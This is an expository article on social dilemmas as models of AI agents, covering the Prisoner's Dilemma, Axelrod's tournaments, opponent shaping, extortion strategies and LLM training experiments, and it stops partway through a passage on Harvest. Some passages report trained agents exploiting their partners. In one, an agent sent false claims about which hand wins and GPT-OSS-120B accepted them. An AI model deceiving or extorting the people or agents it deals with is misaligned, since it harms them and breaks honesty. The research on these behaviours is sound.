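# The Prisoner's Dilemma and other social dilemmas as models of AI agents

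## What are social dilemmas, and what does a payoff matrix say?

A social dilemma is a situation in which all parties do better if all cooperate, but each gains by not cooperating or fears being the only one to cooperate. People who live around a lake face one when each finds it easier to dump rubbish in the water than to cart it away. Economists, biologists and psychologists study such situations through small games with exact rules. AI researchers use the same games to study AI agents, which are programs that choose actions and range from simple learning algorithms to large language models. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

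Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. Cooperating helps the other player at a cost; defecting does not. A payoff matrix is a table giving each player's payoff for every combination of moves. With the usual numbers it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
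| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0); T, the temptation to defect alone (5); and P, the punishment for mutual defection (1).

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore Row's dominant move, meaning the best one whatever the other player does, and the same reasoning applies to Column. Both end up with 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players need to know only their own payoffs to see that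 defecting is better, and nothing about how clever or selfish the other player is.

### Neighbouring games

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other orderings produce other games, two of which are common enough to name here.

| Game | Ordering | Example (T, R, P, S) | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
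| Stag Hunt | R above T and P, S below both | 3, 4, 3, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and hunters may fail to cooperate because each doubts that the other will. With the payoffs above, a hare is worth 3 for certain and the stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts it, so a hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is at least 75% likely to do the same.

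Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving is cooperation, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Each driver does better to keep going if the other swerves, but to swerve if the other keeps going. So in each equilibrium where the players don't randomise, one cooperates and the other takes advantage.

Researchers usually model social dilemmas in larger groups as a public goods game. In a simple version, four players start with 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. Each player ends with 20 points if everyone contributes everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes anything. But each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 25 points and the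 contributors with 15 each. A player who contributes everything alone ends with 5. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributing helps the group, but smaller than the number of players, so that the contributor loses points by contributing.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. They wanted to know whether people play Nash equilibria. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played a version with slightly unequal payoffs a hundred times for pennies. If both had always defected, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents, while if both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar respectively.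 According to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), they earned 40 and 65 cents. In an anecdote from the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation collapsed just before the end.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against equilibrium theory. In the published report, *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding a "split-the-difference" principle to the theory. John Nash, whose equilibrium the experiment was meant to test, objected that they had run one test of a very long game, in which each player could react to what the other had done, rather than a hundred tests of a small game.

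A little later, Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. Staying silent is cooperation, and testifying is defection.

### When the players meet again

Nash's objection has held up well. In a repeated game the same players meet round after round, so defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds. The size of this loss depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another round follows.

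Imagine a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets T now and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

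δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting; the denominator is that gain plus what the player then loses in each later round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5 a game lasts two rounds on average and both courses are worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. (Theorists usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other.)

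Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, because two players who always defect are still in equilibrium at any δ. In effect, repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, where the right move depends on what a player expects the partner to do. If the partner is equally likely to be a permanent retaliator or an unconditional defector, cooperating is worthwhile only when δ is at least 0.6. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile even with only a 6% chance of meeting the retaliator.

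People behave roughly as this would suggest. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments with 2,415 participants. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. But cooperation rates varied widely among games where it could be an equilibrium, and were high only when cooperating made sense even for a player who seriously doubted that their partner would cooperate.

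All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose both players know that the game has 100 rounds. In round 100, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round 99 can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. This is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a game of a million rounds.

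Backward induction predicts people's behavior badly, since they tend to cooperate in long games of fixed length until shortly before the end. The argument probably fails because it assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even a mistaken belief that the partner might be a simple reciprocator can make it rational to cooperate until near the end.

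### Axelrod's tournaments

If no single strategy is best against every partner, one way to compare strategies is to have them play each other. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with computer programs, most of them written by experts in game theory. Fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random, played 200 rounds against each other and against copies of themselves, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The winner was the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

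Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, this time without telling entrants how long the games would be. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing.

Tit-for-tat is an example of a memory-one strategy, a rule that sets the chance of cooperating from the outcome of the previous round alone. Four probabilities describe any such rule once play has begun:

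| Strategy | After both cooperated | After cooperating alone | After defecting alone | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent retaliation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tournaments showed that a program can do well by cooperating with partners who respond in kind, without outscoring any of them. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore a partner. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015; a different Rapoport), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, counted the pairings each program won in the first tournament, and tit-for-tat came last with none. It came first on total points because its games were generally high-scoring.

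Axelrod's tournaments did not show that tit-for-tat is the best way to play. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and changed only the format, splitting the programs into three random groups of five, with a final among the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and the original runner-up won 30%. The eight programs that never defected first took 99.7% of the wins, so Axelrod's advice not to defect first held up better than tit-for-tat's victory.

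Luck played a part in the second tournament as well. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. They also found that the original field was especially favorable to tit-for-tat. When they entered every strategy available in a modern software library, the best of the 1980 programs came only 16th, according to a blog post about the work, *A new preprint* (2025). Almost all of the top fifteen were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that brought more reward.

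Mistakes are also a problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and so on. With even a small steady error rate, their long-run average falls from 3 points a round to 2.25, the same as for two players who choose each move by tossing a coin. More forgiving rules avoid this by sometimes cooperating after a defection.

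### Points and utility

So far the numbers in the matrix have been utilities, which represent everything a player cares about in an outcome. An experimenter can only hand out points or money, and the game in points can differ from the game in utilities. Suppose that both players value each point the other receives at half a point of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to each, defecting alone 5, cooperating alone 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5. The points still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the utilities form a game of Chicken. If both players value the other's points at more than two thirds of their own, cooperation becomes the dominant move and there is no dilemma. So a player who cooperates in a game played for points may not be making a mistake, and philosophers dispute whether such a player was ever in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

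### Three uses of a game

The gap between points and utility matters even more for AI agents, because researchers use these games in three ways and the gap affects each one differently.

A game can be a theory of what an optimising agent would do. Its prediction is reliable only to the extent that the payoffs capture what the agent is actually optimising and the agent is good at optimising it. The theory also has to single out an outcome, as it does in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated game, with a high enough continuation probability, almost any level of cooperation can be an equilibrium, and the theory alone does not determine which one to expect.

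A game can also be a training environment. The designer writes the reward, so it is much clearer what the learning process is pushing towards. The difficulty is in what the agents actually learn. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that games of this kind, including those where cooperating takes a long series of actions, contain many poor equilibria in which learners can settle. Training succeeds if it produces agents that do well with partners they did not train with, cooperating with those who reciprocate and holding their own against those who try to exploit them.

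Finally, a game can test an existing system, such as a language model that reads the rules as text and answers with a move. The test works only if the model understands the payoffs, its choices don't swing with irrelevant changes of wording, and its behavior in the game is evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The model doesn't have to be optimal or even have stable goals. If it cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that does not refute the dominance argument. The model may place some value on the other player's points, it may have misread the table, or it may be repeating what people tend to write about a famous game.

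## Why do learning algorithms tend towards defection, and what changes that?

The simplest learning agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma has one adjustable number, its chance of cooperating. Suppose that two such agents play the one-shot game many times without seeing any earlier result, so that neither can react to the other. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's expected payoff is

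V₁ = pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P.

After each batch of games, the agent shifts p slightly in whichever direction raises V₁. The slope of V₁ as p rises is

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

Neither part of the slope can be positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because T is larger than R and P is larger than S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, agent 1's slope is −1 − q and agent 2's is −1 − p. Both agents' chances of cooperating therefore fall until they reach zero. An agent's chance falls fastest when its partner is most cooperative, because the slope is −2 against a partner that always cooperates and −1 against one that always defects.

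Trial and error leads the agents to defect even if they don't know the payoff matrix or work out that defection is dominant. Yet both would gain if they became more cooperative together. If both cooperate with probability x, raising x for both increases each one's payoff at a rate of 3 − 2x. The agents don't learn to do this because each one follows the slope of its own payoff with its partner's behavior held fixed.

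A designer can reverse the sign of the slope by changing the reward. If each agent receives the sum of both payoffs, the slope becomes 3 − 2q, which is always positive, and both agents learn to cooperate. But an agent trained this way also learns to cooperate with a partner that always defects. Much of the research therefore keeps each agent's own payoff as its reward and changes how the agents learn or which partners they meet.

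### Learning in the repeated game

Repetition gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, if it can discover it. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each round it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

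Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards, as the continuation probability does. In the repeated game, the situation is a record of recent moves.

Sandholm and Crites paired their Q-learners with either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. They varied how many past rounds each learner could see, whether it stored its estimates in a table or a neural network, and how long it explored. Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to tit-for-tat is steady cooperation when the discount factor γ is at least two thirds. But every learner had difficulty when its partner was also learning. Those with longer histories, tables and longer exploration did best.

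Later papers sometimes cite this study as showing that two learners end up always defecting, which is a stronger result than the difficulties Sandholm and Crites describe. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) did find that their paired Q-learners learned to defect every time.

### Why a learning partner is harder

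Tit-for-tat always answers a given move in the same way, so a learner's estimates of its replies steadily improve. If the opponent is also learning, its replies keep changing and the estimates go out of date.

Suppose two Q-learners are both defecting, and one tries cooperating. It gets 0 and its partner gets 5. The first learner's estimate of the value of cooperating falls and its partner's estimate of the value of defecting rises, so both move further from cooperation. To escape mutual defection, they must happen to try cooperating in the same rounds often enough to learn that this gives them a higher reward. They must also learn to retaliate, or each will soon learn that defecting against a cooperative partner gives an even higher one.

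*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as retrospective, because it improves an agent's behavior against past data. By the time the agent has improved, the partner that produced the data has changed too. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

One remedy is to make defection reduce the learner's own reward. In a second experiment, Anastassacos and colleagues let agents choose their partners after seeing each agent's most recent move. The agents first learned to defect. After about 2,500 training episodes they had become good at picking out cooperators to exploit. But this meant cooperators played more games and had more chances to earn rewards. From about 5,000 episodes agents increasingly retaliated against exploiters, and by about 15,000 most were cooperating and playing something like tit-for-tat.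 Agents with equally selfish rewards defected throughout when the experimenters matched them at random, so the choice of partner made the difference.

### Learning that the partner is learning

A more direct approach is to give the agent a model of how its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, LOLA. Researchers call the general approach opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner in cooperation.

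Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine each agent's play. For a memory-one strategy these are the chance of cooperating in the first round and the four chances that depend on the previous round. An ordinary learner, which this literature calls naive, climbs the slope of its own payoff:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The symbol ∇₁ means the slope with respect to agent 1's numbers. A LOLA agent first works out the step that a naive partner would take next, η∇₂V₂, where η is the partner's learning rate. It then climbs the slope of the payoff it would receive after that step. For small steps, this adds one term to the naive update:

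αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when the partner's behavior changes. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behavior alters the direction in which the partner learns. Together they push agent 1 towards behavior that leads the partner to learn in ways that benefit agent 1.

In the one-shot game, accounting for the partner's learning doesn't help agent 1 learn to cooperate. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agent 1 cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Agent 1 gains when q rises, but the slope of the partner's expected payoff with respect to q is −1 − p, so the partner learns to defect faster when agent 1 cooperates more. The extra term that accounts for the partner's learning therefore pushes agent 1 towards defection, as its ordinary gradient already does.

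In a repeated game agent 1 can make its cooperation conditional. Suppose it cooperates with probability *a* after the partner has cooperated and never after the partner has defected, while the partner is a naive learner that cooperates with a fixed probability q. Over a long game, the slope of the partner's average payoff as q rises is

a(4 − 2q) − 1.

If *a* is 0, the slope is −1 and the partner learns to defect. If *a* is 1, agent 1 is playing tit-for-tat, the slope is 3 − 2q, and the partner learns to cooperate. A naive learner in agent 1's place would lower *a*, because cooperating reduces its score as long as q stays the same. The LOLA term pushes *a* up, because it includes the effect of the later rise in q.

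Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of each kind of learner in the repeated game, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and LOLA agents averaged −1.06. About 81% of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, compared with 21% of naive learners. When the agents estimated the slopes from sampled games rather than calculating them exactly, LOLA's average fell to −1.17 and its tit-for-tat rate fell to 66%.

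Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. The table gives the row agent's average payoff per round.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever method its partner uses. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the partner is a LOLA agent, earned −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, which is worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earns. There was therefore no sign here of an arms race towards more elaborate versions.

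In its basic form, however, LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from the partner's moves, but the results were less reliable in a simple simulated world. Each LOLA agent also assumes that its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

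### Extortion

Agent 1 in the example above doesn't have to reciprocate every time. The partner's slope, *a*(4 − 2*q*) − 1, is positive at every value of *q* as long as *a* is more than one half. If *a* is 0.6, the partner still learns to cooperate in every round. Agent 1 then averages 3.8 points and the partner 1.8. The partner keeps cooperating because its own score would fall if it cooperated less often.

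Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of memory-one strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, that make this kind of control exact. These strategies enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does. Some set the partner's average payoff. Others, called extortionate, guarantee the player using them a larger share of any gains above mutual defection.

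For example, the strategy in the next table forces the relation

s₁ − 1 = 2(s₂ − 1),

where s₁ is the extortioner's average payoff and s₂ the partner's. In other words, the extortioner gains twice as much as the partner over the 1 point that both would get from mutual defection.

| Extortioner's last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | 2(s₂ − 1) − (s₁ − 1) for that round |
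|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Cooperated alone | 0.1 | −0.9 | 9 |
| Defected alone | 0.6 | +0.6 | −6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the last column is −10 times the number beside it, so the last column must average zero too. This is the relation above, and it holds however the partner plays.

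The partner can only choose where on the line to end up. If it always defects, both players get 1. If it tosses a coin each round, the extortioner averages 2.47 and the partner 1.74. If it always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.5 and the partner 2.25. A learner that adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate fully, even though it earns less than the 3 points it would get if both players always cooperated.

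A partner who saw the game as a negotiation might refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offered better terms. If both went back to permanent defection, the partner would lose 1.25 points a round and the extortioner 2.5. But people don't always refuse. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), an extortionate computer strategy earned more against people than a generous one did when the game was long enough and the people knew they were playing a computer.

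Extortion does badly against itself. Two copies of the strategy in the table will eventually both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

### When both sides shape

This weakness is useful in training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on their total reward over a series of games, while naive partners updated their behavior between games. The agents could therefore observe how their play affected what a partner learned, without access to the partner's parameters.

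Against naive learners, these learning-aware agents became extortionate, even when they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues then continued training two extortionate agents against each other, and both became cooperative. An extortioner makes it profitable for its partner to cooperate more, so each agent gave the other an incentive to cooperate.

Agents learned to cooperate in groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents, but groups of only learning-aware agents continued to defect against each other. Naive partners gave the agents a reason to stop defecting, and learning-aware partners then removed the benefit of extortion.

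The same account explains why LOLA works and when it fails. With only a few imagined learning steps, LOLA's model of the partner stays close to the real partner, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the model becomes more like a naive learner that can be exploited, so each agent keeps trying to extort the other and both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against one of the resulting strategies, and the strategy extorted the learner.

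In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed the separate naive learners. They trained agents that adapt during a game by reading its history, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated memory-one strategy. It wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves over 100 rounds.

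Weis and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told them who their partner was or trained them only against another learner.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against the random strategies, and it learned to identify its partner's strategy and play the best reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. So an agent that adapts quickly to its partner can be extorted for the same reason as a naive learner. When they trained two of the extorting agents against each other, both became cooperative. These were small networks trained only on this game. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models, which also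 adapt in context, could learn to cooperate in the same way, but they did not test any.

### Training language models

Language models start from a different place because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, and usually also to be helpful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this keeps them from drifting towards defection. They had copies of open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play each other, and rewarded each player for its own score. To make it harder for the models to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma, they removed its name and called the moves A and B.

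In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the language models began with a higher average reward than mutual defection would give, and training drove it down to that level. Training also ended in greedy play in two bargaining games. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to it. In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Neither can see the other's hand, so they exchange messages to work out who values the coins more, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Both players do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more have them all. The trained models told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins even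 when the other player valued them more.

Piche and colleagues then adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which is much cheaper to compute than LOLA. It depends on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round t in proportion to its advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

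A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k),

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has been doing better than average, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that also benefit agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing worse, training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The update therefore builds reciprocity into the learning rule. It requires the partner's advantages during training, but the finished model plays without them.

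In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen models trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round with each other, compared with 1.0 when Piche and colleagues removed the added term. Against a permanent defector, they lost only the first round. The table of Trust-and-Split results shows how they treated other kinds of partner. The "greedy" models were trained on their own reward, and the "cooperative" models on the sum of both players' rewards.

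| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperative models did best among themselves and worst against a greedy partner. Models trained with Advantage Alignment achieved less of the joint gain but were much harder to exploit. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, as might be expected of a selfish agent whose partner never retaliates.

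A tougher test is to train a new agent to beat a fixed one. When the fixed agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to take most of the gains in Trust-and-Split. Some of its messages misstated which hand wins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted these false claims. The new agent learned to cooperate when the fixed agent was a model trained with Advantage Alignment.

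The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs ended up producing malformed output.

Shaping can also exploit a partner much more harshly than any fixed extortion strategy. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of a small Gemma model. One updated after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five games, using its total reward. The shaper averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners ended with 1 point each from mutual defection.

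The partner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1 point a round, so it had not settled on its best reply. The shaper exploited the partner's learning process by cooperating enough early in training to keep the partner cooperative, then gradually withdrawing its own cooperation. The outcome of shaping depends on the shaper's goal. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation and left its partner's unchanged, the same method led both to cooperate in every run.

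### Reward-trained agents and people

These experiments give fairly clear evidence that agents are likely to learn to defect, even if they start out cooperative, when developers train them together, reward each for its own results and let each treat the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. This doesn't apply to every model trained with reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems hasn't been trained on the one-shot game's incentive to defect, so these experiments don't show how it would treat a partner.

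It is less clear how much learning algorithms must be modified to avoid the problem. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by varying the partners. Piche and colleagues tried something similar by training models against earlier versions of themselves without the Advantage Alignment term, but every run ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of one model may be too alike. Neither group trained language models against a wide range of fixed strategies, which would be an obvious next experiment. Cooperation is also not always what the public would want, since pricing programs that learn to cooperate with each other can raise prices for buyers.

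We can infer very little about people from the drift towards defection, because it depends on the learner valuing only its own points. For an agent that values its partner's points at more than two thirds of its own, cooperation is the dominant move, and the same learning process leads to it. People also bring expectations and habits to the game that a randomly initialised program lacks, and they play for dozens of rounds rather than thousands of training episodes. In the first experiment at RAND, Alchian and Williams cooperated in most of their hundred rounds, which would have given a naive learner little time to learn anything.

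## What changes when cooperation takes many steps?

In the games described so far, an agent cooperates by choosing one move. But anyone around the lake who wants to keep the water clean must load up the rubbish and drive it to the dump every week, and may manage this only some of the time.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that games like the Prisoner's Dilemma leave out several features of real dilemmas. Real dilemmas extend over time. Cooperation in them comes in degrees and is a property of a policy, meaning an agent's whole way of responding to what it observes. Each party sees only part of the situation, but may notice what another is starting to do and react to it. Agents also have to learn how to carry out a choice while still learning which choice to make.

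Leibo and colleagues proposed studying sequential social dilemmas instead. A sequential social dilemma is a game that unfolds over many steps, together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose average payoffs meet these conditions:

- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.
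- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

### Measuring a payoff matrix

Nobody can write down the payoffs of a game where cooperation takes many steps in advance, so researchers estimate them by experiment. They train some agents in conditions that produce peaceful behavior and others in conditions that produce aggression. Then they play the trained policies against each other and average the scores to get an empirical payoff matrix.

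Here is an invented example with two matches for each pairing. The numbers are apples collected by the first and second player.

| Pairing | First match | Second match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful and peaceful | 32, 28 | 28, 32 | 30, 30 |
| Peaceful and aggressive | 6, 43 | 10, 37 | 8, 40 |
| Aggressive and aggressive | 17, 13 | 13, 17 | 15, 15 |

R is 30, S is 8, T is 40 and P is 15, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the aggressive policy is the dominant move.

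The matrix depends on where the researchers draw the line between cooperation and defection. It leaves out policies that fall in neither set, such as attacking only after being attacked, which might do better than either of the two policies it includes. The matrix also doesn't show how hard each policy was to learn, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. They can also fire a beam, and two hits put a player out of the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

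Leibo and colleagues trained independent Q-learners with neural networks for 40 million steps on versions of Gathering that varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a player from the game. The agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce and when hits removed rivals for longer. When apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, the agents had no reason to fight. Most versions that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never did.

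In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the group bonus or increased the distance. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the empirical matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

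The two games can therefore have the same kind of matrix. But when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents' behavior changed in opposite directions in the two games.

| | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | Collect apples peacefully | Hunt together |
| **Defection** | Shoot the other player | Hunt alone |
| **Harder to learn** | Defection, because the agent must aim at a moving rival | Cooperation, because the agent must coordinate with its partner |
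| **Effect of a larger network** | More defection | Less defection |

On this account, a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behavior is more complicated. The explanation is plausible, but a more direct test would be to make the beam easier to aim and see whether the effect shrinks. If it's right, we shouldn't expect more capable learners to be either more or less cooperative in general.

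In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. This conflicts with the theory of repeated games, in which giving more weight to later rewards makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, the reason is probably that shooting a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it can pick apples undisturbed.

### Harvest: too many apple pickers

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers often instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows how one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting depend on how many other players cooperate.

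Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a larger world, now called Harvest, where apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple at each step if more than four apples are close by, but a 1% chance if there are only one or two, so the average wait rises from 10 steps to 100. Once agents have stripped a patch, it stays bare until the game resets after about 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps.

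A single agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around, picked the apples they came across and stopped using the beam. Apples remained plentiful.
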